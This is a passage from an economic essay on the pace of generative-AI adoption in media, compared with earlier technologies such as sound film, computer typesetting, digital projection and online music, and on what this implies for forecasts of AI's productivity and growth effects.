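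China has stricter labelling rules than the United States and has required licences or registration for vertical dramas since June 2024. It has no independent actors' union that could strike over AI. If Chinese studios have adopted AI serials faster, regulation is unlikely to be the decisive brake, and labour contracts may matter more. Ownership also differs. ByteDance owns a popular web-novel app, a leading short-drama app and a family of video generators, so it can adapt its own story with its own model and show it on its own service. An American producer would need agreements with several firms to do the same. Lower Chinese wages, however, weaken the incentive to adopt AI by reducing what it can save. This is the weakest of the comparisons because it lacks comparable counts of AI serials in the two countries.

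Hollywood's falling output affects all the comparisons over time. The channel FX counted about 600 scripted series on American television in 2022 and 516 in 2023. FilmLA, which issues filming permits in Los Angeles, recorded 19,694 shooting days in 2025, 16% fewer than the year before. Studios under pressure want cheaper methods, so their use of AI might have risen after 2023 even if the tools and contracts had not changed. The slump also left many crew members and actors out of work, which makes human labour easier to hire and gives workers more reason to fight for AI limits. The decline began before the 2023 contracts or AI could have had much effect, so any claim that the contracts held AI back, or that AI took jobs, has to allow for it.

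### Did the work move to new firms?

Supporters of the bypass argument say that frictions move AI work to new firms instead of stopping it. An established studio must consider its union agreements, insurer and reputation, while a newcomer has none of these and can use whatever works. If the newcomer's product is good enough, audiences move too, and measuring adoption among established firms would miss most of the change. Woodbridge and O'Hare argue that a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can approach the surface quality of a full studio's 2020 work. Davies describes British creative firms that haven't adopted AI but experience it "mainly as an external market force" that changes prices and bargaining power.

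Getty's ban is a small example, and the AI-written books that self-publishers put on Amazon are a larger one. Vertical drama shows that a new format can win a mass audience without the major studios or, in the United States, their contracts. Local news may be another case. Deck quotes an investigation by Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, into whether bots were running several local titles. On one of them, at least three journalists' author pages carried stories they hadn't written.

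The main objection is that production is only part of what a media company does. New entrants still need finance, recognisable names and a way to reach people. The $187 million spent on political adverts paid for audiences, and the sponsors already had donors and famous candidates. Kalshi's advert cost $2,000 to make, but its slot during the NBA finals cost many times more. Vertical-drama apps spend heavily on social media advertising to find viewers. If a newcomer's film costs $5 million to make and $5 million to promote, halving the production cost with AI lowers the total by only a quarter.

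Successful newcomers often end up working with established companies. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, wrote lyrics and had Suno sing them under the name Xania Monet. The songs found listeners in 2025, and she signed with the music company Hallwood Media after bids that reportedly reached $3 million. The suspect news sites in Philadelphia used the names of established local papers. OpenAI's Sora app had plenty of money and publicity behind it, but it closed after most of its new users left.

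The bypass argument is therefore strongest for cheap work that audiences find through an algorithm or see without choosing it, such as adverts, genre novels, background music and phone serials. It is weak for feature films and literary fiction, where fame and trust are a large part of the product. But if people spend more of their evenings on phone serials and fewer on films, studios would lose revenue to firms their unions can't bargain with. SAG-AFTRA has prepared little for that. If the major studios move into vertical drama and talks on terms fail, its remedy under the 2026 contract is to publish recommendations for actors negotiating on their own.

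## How long did earlier technologies take in media?

Sound film replaced silent film in Hollywood in about four years. Computer typesetting, digital cinema projection and licensed online music each took more than ten years to spread through their industries. ChatGPT was four years old in late 2026, and good video generators were younger, so by these standards media companies haven't been slow to take up generative AI.

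### Sound film

In 1926 Warner Brothers showed New York audiences Vitaphone, which played a disc in time with the film. By the autumn of 1930 Hollywood made only sound films, and Gomery notes that no major company collapsed during the change. Cinemas took a little longer to convert. *Exhibition*, by the film historian Donald Crafton, cites a trade census of 1 July 1929 that counted 5,251 American cinemas with sound equipment, just under a quarter of the total. Equipment makers thought that only about 12,000 of the 20,000 cinemas in the United States and Canada could afford it, according to Harvard Business Reports (1930). EBSCO's *Sound Technology Revolutionizes the Motion-Picture Industry* puts the number converted during the transition at 15,000.

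Large cinemas converted to sound quickly because they paid for the equipment and kept the savings. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, calculates that an orchestra of 15 players at $60 a week cost $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000. Before running costs, the equipment paid for itself in under four months. A small cinema with one pianist at $40 a week spent $2,080 a year on music. Equipment at $9,000, the price for a medium-sized cinema, would have taken more than four years to pay off. Many small cinemas closed instead, partly because the studios were phasing out silent films.

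Union contracts delayed job losses in some cities. A cinema might have to keep its orchestra until the contract ended or pay the union to cancel it. *Labor Troubles*, another of Crafton's chapters, describes a St Louis cinema that paid seven musicians a full week's wages to play for two or three minutes between films. The American Federation of Musicians also spent nearly $1 million on a campaign against "canned music". More than three million people sent in coupons supporting the campaign but still went to the talkies. Cinemas employed about 22,000 musicians in 1926 and around 5,000 for most of the 1930s, though the Depression would have eliminated some of those jobs anyway.

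Sound equipment briefly helped projectionists. Many cinemas replaced one operator and a boy helper with two licensed operators. The projectionists' and stagehands' union grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, according to government figures quoted in Harry Geduld's history *The Birth of the Talkies*. But the equipment soon became easier to run, and when contracts began to expire in 1930, New York projectionists accepted a 25% pay cut.

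Film companies took a larger part of the gain from sound. Hanssen showed in *Revenue-Sharing in Movie Exhibition and the Arrival of Sound* (2002) that sound led them to charge cinemas a share of ticket sales instead of the flat daily fee they had charged for most silent films.

### Records and the musicians' strike

By the 1940s, more than half of the music on American radio came from recordings. James Petrillo, the president of the musicians' union, argued that unlike other workers who lost jobs to machines, musicians made the recordings that replaced them. In August 1942 he ordered members to stop recording.

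The companies could hold out for a while because they had stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac, which was used to make records, limited how many they could press anyway. But Decca gave in after 13 months and began recording new songs while its larger rivals could not. Columbia and RCA Victor feared that their stars would leave for Decca, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz had already ended his exclusive contract with RCA. Both companies signed in November 1944, after Petrillo had refused President Roosevelt's request to end the strike.

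About 600 companies eventually agreed to pay the union a fee on each record, from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent disc to five cents on a two-dollar one. The trade paper *Motion Picture Herald* (1944) called this the first time an American company had paid a union a fee on each item it made. The fees paid musicians to give free public concerts. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* explains that Petrillo wanted employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by technology. The record fee is the closest precedent for the "Tilly tax" that film studios refused in 2026, though record companies paid it on top of the recording musicians' wages, not in place of them.

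The fund collected $4.5 million by 1947, according to its successor, the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022). That year Congress barred employers from paying into funds controlled solely by a union. Musicians stopped recording again for most of 1948, until the companies agreed to pay an independent trustee. Hits Daily Double's *MPTF Turns 75* reports that the fund has since distributed about $620 million.

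The strike did little to stop records from replacing live musicians. A fee of one or two per cent of a record's price was too small to deter anyone from making records, and radio stations paid nothing. Leiter points out that the union gave up one of its main aims, keeping phonograph records off the air.

### Computer typesetting

Newspapers set their type on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal, until computers replaced both the machines and their operators. The New York Sun's *Bert Powers, 84, Headed Union of Typographers* reports that New York printers struck for 114 days in 1962 and 1963 over automated typesetting. According to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019), the *New York Times* first aimed to computerise in 1964, but the city's publishers bargained away the right to new automation a year later. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*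 describes how the *New York Post* tried to install a computer, but the publisher gave up the machine after the union demanded half of the wage savings.

Computers spread faster outside New York. Grunwald (1971) quotes trade figures of 1,093 typesetting installations worldwide in 1969, about 900 of them in the United States. New York was not as far behind as these figures suggest, because many early computers only worked out where to break lines and punched the result onto a tape that drove the old hot-metal machines. Electronic editing terminals went on sale in 1970, the year the *Times* began planning its conversion, according to Fleischman's *The Magic Kingdom of Technology* (1977).

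In May 1974, the *Daily News* printed two million copies a day during a printers' strike, which weakened the printers' bargaining position. Two months later, their union signed an eleven-year contract that let the publishers automate. In return, the contract effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the *Times* (History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). Members approved it by 1,009 to 41 (Time's *New York Goes Modern*).

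The *Times* still needed four years to finish the change, and printed its last Linotype edition on 2 July 1978. Rupp notes that American newspapers already had more than 10,000 computer terminals by then. The union clearly accounts for only part of the 14 years between the paper's first plan and its last hot-metal edition, because the technology improved a great deal between 1964 and 1970 and the conversion was slow even after the printers had agreed to it.

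Job guarantees spread the cost over decades. Detroit newspapers were still offering $70,000 each to about 90 printers with lifetime guarantees after a strike that ended in 1997, according to the communications workers' union, CWA. The earlier 114-day strike in New York hastened the closure of the *New York Mirror* (Time's *Settlement in New York*).

### Digital cinema projection

Digital projectors good enough to replace film appeared in the late 1990s. The obstacle to adoption was that cinemas would pay for them while distributors would save the money; no union opposed them. Karagosian (2017), in *Virtual Print Fee Basics*, puts the cost of a film print at about $1,500 and a digital copy at about $300. American studios could save around $850 million a year, but cinemas would have to spend about $3 billion on equipment. Richardson, in *Will Independent Films Benefit From Digital Projection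 Conversion?*, explains that few owners would spend $100,000 per projection booth to replace projectors that worked well.

Suppose the equipment costs a cinema *C* and brings it a gain of *e*, while distributors gain *d*. If *e* is less than *C*, the cinema won't buy, even when *e* + *d* is greater than *C* and the industry would benefit. If the distributors pay the cinema more than *C* − *e* but less than *d* toward the equipment, both sides are better off.

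The virtual print fee was such a payment. Each time a distributor sent a cinema a digital copy, it paid part of what it saved by not making a film print, often to a company that had financed the projector. On Karagosian's figures, passing on two-thirds of the savings would have repaid the $3 billion in just over five years, before interest.

Cinemas also had concerns about switching to digital that money alone could not resolve. Fithian (2002), writing about the issues for American cinema owners, wanted agreement on technical standards, control and security first. Bordwell, in *Pandora's Digital Box*, thinks owners were right to be cautious, because they could have wasted millions if the technology had not caught on. Digital projection became the norm around 2011, helped by 3D films, for which cinemas could charge more.

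The fee suited large distributors better than small ones. Independent distributors told Europa Distribution that they often had to pay again when a copy moved to a cinema with a different financing company, which made digital distribution of specialised films more expensive than 35mm.

### Online music

Napster, a program that let people copy songs from one another's computers, appeared in 1999 and had tens of millions of users within two years. The record labels sued, and Napster shut its free service in 2001. Similar programs replaced it, and global record sales fell for most of the next 15 years. Spotify launched its licensed streaming service in 2008.

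Recorded music sales have grown every year since 2015. *Global Music Report 2026* (2026), from the labels' international trade body, IFPI, puts 2025 revenue at $31.7 billion and the number of people using paid streaming accounts at 837 million. Streaming brought in 69.6% of that revenue, according to Music Week's *IFPI*. After inflation, sales are still below their 1999 level, because the 2025 total is worth roughly $16 billion in 1999 dollars and sales that year were above $20 billion.

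Listeners adopted online music almost at once, but the industry took 16 years to start growing again. Licensing disputes explain only part of that delay, because streaming also needed smartphones and fast mobile connections, which few people had before about 2010.

### The lags compared

The dates are approximate, and the cases are mostly American.

| Technology | Working version | Most of the industry | Lag | What held it up | What ended the delay |
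|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound film | 1926 | 1930 | 4 years | Musicians' contracts, cost for small cinemas | Savings on orchestras, end of silent films |
| Records on radio | 1920s | 1940s | Up to 20 years | Sound quality, union pressure for live players | Better records; the 1944 fee came later |
| Computer typesetting | Early 1960s | Late 1970s | About 15 years | Early machines' limits, printers' unions | Better machines, job guarantees |
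| Digital projection | Late 1990s | About 2011 | About 12 years | Cinemas paid, distributors saved | Virtual print fee, shared standards |
| Online music | 1999 | 2015 | 16 years | Copyright disputes, slow connections | Licensed subscriptions, smartphones |

### Did the delays change the outcome?

In four of the five cases, the frictions affected when the technology spread and who gained from it much more than whether it was adopted. Records, sound films, computers and digital projectors all replaced what came before, but the people who lost work or paid for equipment were treated very differently depending on whether the industry still needed them when they bargained.

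Cinema musicians got little because a cinema could show a sound film without them. By 1931 their union's president admitted that it could no longer close a single theatre. But recording musicians got a permanent fund because nobody could make a new orchestral record without them. The New York printers won their guarantee just as the *Daily News* was showing it could publish without them, and they would probably have got less a few years later. This suggests that performers and crews will get better terms if they bargain before AI can do their jobs rather than after.

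An argument associated with the economist Ronald Coase explains why vetoes rarely stop a technology for good. If the technology saves more than it costs the people who can block it, those who gain can pay them to agree and still come out ahead. The two sides then agree on a price, and the technology spreads. The argument fails when there are too many people to pay or when they don't want money. An audience that wants a human actor can't be bought out, and neither can a novelist who refuses on principle to license a book.

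Online music is a partial exception, because copyright changed the product as well as the timing. Most listeners now pay a subscription or hear adverts, and the labels decide which services can offer their songs. Without copyright, free copying might have become the normal way to get music. Udio's switch to a closed service after its settlement with Universal is more like what happened to online music than like the cinema musicians' defeat.

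The cases are also biased because they include only technologies that succeeded, leaving out failures such as 3D film in the 1950s. Digital audio tape, which let people make near-perfect copies of recordings, also failed. It reached shops in 1987 despite strong opposition from the record labels, and American consumers never took it up in large numbers. High prices were partly to blame, but the labels' opposition may also have contributed. The start dates are biased too. Inventors demonstrated films with sound long before 1926, but historians usually count from the version that caught on, which makes the lag look shorter.

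A technology can also look like a failure for a long time. The first high-power FM radio station dates from 1939, and in 1953 Leiter blamed FM's slow progress on a public that wasn't buying the sets and investors who wouldn't take the risk. Americans didn't listen to FM more than AM until the late 1970s. A list of successful technologies from the 1950s would have left FM out. The idea that institutions only delay the inevitable would also have much weaker support if such lists included every failure.

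## What does this imply for forecasts of AI's economic effect?

The *New York Times* replaced its Linotype machines with computers in 1978, after years of union resistance, so anyone who expected the savings by 1970 would have been eight years early. Most forecasts of AI's economic effect have a similar problem because they cover a fixed period, often ten years. A ten-year forecast would leave out even a large, permanent gain if it arrived in year twelve.

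### Where adoption enters the arithmetic

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known cautious forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital. Cheaper work of one kind raises that figure in proportion to its share of all costs, so he multiplied three numbers:

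19.9% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those profitable to automate × 14.4% saved on each ≈ 0.66%.

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the total to 0.53%, because the experiments on AI's savings had mostly tested tasks that are easy to learn and check.

All three inputs are now old. The exposure figure is based on 2023 ratings of which job tasks a language model could speed up. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected impact of generative AI on future productivity growth* puts the exposed share of labour income at 40%, almost double that figure. The 14.4% is labour's share of costs multiplied by 27%, the average time workers saved in two experiments with early models. If labour's share is 57%, as in some versions of the calculation, the total rises only to 0.7%.

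The 23% figure is probably the most outdated. It comes from a study of how often firms would save money by using computer vision to automate visual tasks. Firms usually had to pay for their own vision systems, whereas they can rent a chatbot by the month. The figure also counts tasks as automated based on cost alone, even if a contract forbids it or customers object, so a forecaster who thinks institutions matter has to account for them separately.

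*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to project that AI will raise productivity on exposed tasks by an average of 175% over the decade. It multiplies that by 19.9% exposure and a 57% labour share but leaves out the 23%, which gives a gain of about 20%, thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

Much of the difference comes from treating a 175% productivity gain as a cost saving. Acemoglu's formula uses the share of cost that firms save, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who is 175% more productive finishes in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour cost, or about 36% of the total cost. The ten-year gain is then about 7%, and multiplying by Acemoglu's 23% would lower it to 1.7%.

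The table applies the formula to the older and newer inputs.

| Share of exposed tasks that firms automate | 19.9% exposed, 14.4% saved | 40% exposed, 14.4% saved | 19.9% exposed, 36% saved | 40% exposed, 36% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 23% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 14.5% |

Adoption matters about as much as better models do. Raising it from 23% to 50% roughly doubles any of these forecasts, as does using Penn Wharton's exposure figure. Economists who accept the method can therefore still reach very different forecasts. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a reply to Acemoglu by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of the empirical choices and got 0.7 of a percentage point a year, at least seven times his figure.

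### What media adds to the total

Suppose that media makes up 1% of GDP and that AI eventually cuts half of its costs by 30%. Output rises by 1% × 50% × 30%, or 0.15%. In the United States, with a GDP of about $30 trillion, that is about $45 billion a year. The 1% is a round number, but it is probably not much too low, since Jones and Tonetti put American publishing, including software, at under 1.7% of GDP in 2021.

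If contracts and lawsuits delay the whole process by five years, the economy still ends up 0.15% larger. It loses five years of the gain, about $225 billion in this example, but nothing after that. But in a ten-year forecast where the gain would otherwise have built up evenly, only half of it arrives before the forecast ends, so the delay looks like a permanent loss of 0.075%.

Most media companies are far from saving 30% on half their costs. If AI halves the cost of 2% of the work, which is a generous reading of Netflix's position, the economy gains 0.01%. A gain that small would be hard to detect in economic statistics, and GDP omits some of the benefits, such as readers' wider choice of cheap ebooks.

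Even complete automation of media would add little. Jones and Tonetti derive the gain from making one part of the economy infinitely productive. If that part has a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, all kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions. If σ were 1, infinite output from any single task would make the whole economy infinitely productive, which is plainly false. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3.

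| What AI does perfectly and for free | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Half of all paid labour | 33% | 19% | 50% |

Media industries therefore have a negligible direct effect on growth forecasts, but they give forecasters evidence about how quickly firms adopt tools that work.

### Why forecasters disagree about speed

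Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but say that "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit how fast society changes. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that AI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution. He says his and Kapoor's framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

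Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect productivity gains to be delayed even in firms that adopt AI at once, because the firms must first invest in reorganising. They call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. If everyone at an animation studio spends one day a week for a year rebuilding its production process around AI, the studio delivers a fifth less work that year. Its measured productivity falls because official statistics don't count the better process as output. Later, the new process raises output, and the statistics overstate the productivity gain because they don't count the process as an input. Weak productivity figures in 2026 could therefore be followed by large gains or by none, since a useless technology would produce the same early dip.

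Jones and Tonetti argue that AI's economic effect is limited by the tasks machines still do badly, which they call weak links. For example, a film with free visual effects still needs a good script. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same period, American growth stayed at about 2% a year.

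In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation raises growth because machines improve faster than people, so productivity in a task grows faster once a machine does it. Automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) stresses that the large gains arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

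The historical measurements behind this model are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic." In private business, the lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 if automation had happened at half the estimated rate.

AI optimists dispute a different part of the argument. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. The post therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of their paper it discusses. The literature review in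 *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also describes a recent economic model that produces runaway growth despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

Some optimists also expect AI to bypass existing organisations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay on fully automated firms emphasises the collective advantages of AI workers. A company can copy its best AI worker a thousand times, and each copy knows everything the original knew. Such a firm would have no staff to retrain and no union to bargain with. The economy would change as new firms took customers from old ones, without the old ones having to adopt AI first.

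Newcomers in media have often struggled to find an audience, even when they could produce cheaply. An AI-run firm would face the same difficulty, though probably less when selling to other businesses, which care more about price and reliability than about who made the product.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated AI's future in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Their estimates differ mostly because they disagree about whether AI systems can greatly speed up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

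Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, when Erdil was helping to launch Mechanize, he expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. Full automation and artificial general intelligence aren't quite the same thing, but his forecast has clearly moved much earlier.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) also shortens his forecast. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He argues that AI research suits AI systems even better, because a laboratory can test whether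 a change improves a model without needing a new theory to explain why.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models' weak ability to learn makes them less productive, and that GPT-6 will not automate all white-collar work. Kapoor and colleagues share some of this doubt about AI's ability to do research. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier AI agents wrote.

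In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the transformation could take a century. He calls AI a "rounding error" in everyday life and argues that society resists change more than it did in earlier periods of rapid technological progress. He wrote this in September 2026, when generative AI was already used in many of the articles, press releases and books that people read. Lambert may still be right about how people experience AI, since readers seldom notice that a chatbot drafted a press release.

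The largest survey of AI researchers also suggests a long delay between AI becoming capable of work and the economy using it for that work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it did not give the same chance of automating every occupation until 2116. Different wording probably explains part of that 69-year gap, since an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. The survey is also out of date. The forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and most of the progress that changed Patel's mind came after the 2023 survey.

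### Software and medicine

Media is a poor model for the rest of the economy, where three differences suggest AI should spread faster. Copyright is central to what a film company sells but matters little to a warehouse or an insurer. Unions cover most writing and acting for the major studios, but only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to one. People care much more about who sang a song than about who processed their tax return.

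Other features of media should have led it to adopt generative AI faster than most industries. Its products are files, which firms can make and deliver digitally. A badly generated crowd in the background of a film injures nobody, and a self-publisher can sell a book without an expert's approval. Builders and nurses, by contrast, have to be physically present, and their mistakes can kill people.

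AI uptake has been faster in software, where most of the obstacles are missing. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic owns its code, keeps much of it secret and has no union to consult. Patel reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, a pace no media company has come close to.

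Software also has weak links. According to Patel, the independent evaluator METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. If writing code had taken up 90% of researchers' time and AI had cut that time to zero, progress would have been ten times as fast. A doubling suggests that about half the work is something else, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and checking the results. That is still a large gain for one year, since the American economy takes about 35 years to double at its usual growth rate.

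Medicine is closer to film, because the Mayo Clinic, much like Netflix, uses AI widely without handing over the whole job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to the magazine Prospect, the clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has hired 55% more radiologists since then. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Cheaper readings may also lead doctors to order more scans.

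Drug development depends even more on permission. Kapoor and colleagues give clinical trials as the obvious bottleneck, since they take years however much AI speeds up drug discovery. For example, if discovery takes three years and trials take seven, instant discovery would cut the total by only 30%. Unlike a union's notice period, trials also show whether the drug is safe. Regulators may be able to speed them up with computer simulations, but it would be unreasonable to treat all seven years as inertia.

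Law falls somewhere in between. Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on AI legal advice, which stop clients from buying it directly. A lawyer can still draft the same advice with a chatbot and sign it, much as an editor can approve a machine-written article. AI can therefore be widely used, but the price of legal advice falls less than it would if clients didn't need the lawyer.

### Which forecasts should change

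The media evidence is most relevant to Acemoglu's estimate that AI will be used for 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, AI text was in about half of American press releases and most new Kindle books, with newspapers about two years behind the books. Writing is the easiest case, and many of these texts were only partly machine-written, but Acemoglu was forecasting ten years ahead, so half of all exposed tasks seems a more reasonable guess than 23%. Reducing that half by a fifth to allow for a two-year institutional delay gives 40%. With his other inputs unchanged, the ten-year productivity gain rises from 0.66% to about 1.1%.

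| Forecast | Change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: 0.66% more productivity in ten years | Up | To about 1.1% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*: 20% more in ten years | Down | To about 3%, mostly from correcting the cost saving |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: large effects take decades | Sooner, for work that people deliver as files | To about 10 to 15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti: 2.5% growth by 2075 | Little or none | Their model already includes weak links |
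| Bayesian Investor: at least 30% growth by 2040 | Later | By about two to four years |
| Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo: dates for AI that can do AI research | None | Laboratories face few of these frictions |

These sizes are judgements, and the one for Bayesian Investor is the roughest. Two years is the gap between newspapers and Kindle books, and four years is the length of the new Hollywood contracts. A delay of that length can't settle the disagreement between forecasts of 2.5% and 30% growth, because it only moves the date. Even if every industry resisted AI as film has, 30% growth that would otherwise have arrived in 2040 would arrive by 2044.

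Tasks that people never hand over could matter much more. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines do 95% of tasks perfectly and people must always do the other 5%. With their value for σ, output rises about 3.6-fold and then grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining work. They give professional sport as an example of work that people may keep for decades. Acting and literary fiction may also stay with people if audiences keep asking for humans.

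But entertainment is probably a weak example of such a limit. A car without brakes is useless, but someone who can't get a new film with human actors can watch an old one, a generated one or a football match. If σ is higher for entertainment than for the parts of a car, keeping human actors would make some films expensive without slowing the whole economy. A lasting demand for human nurses, teachers or judges would be a stronger reason to lower long-run growth forecasts, though the media record offers little evidence about whether that demand exists.
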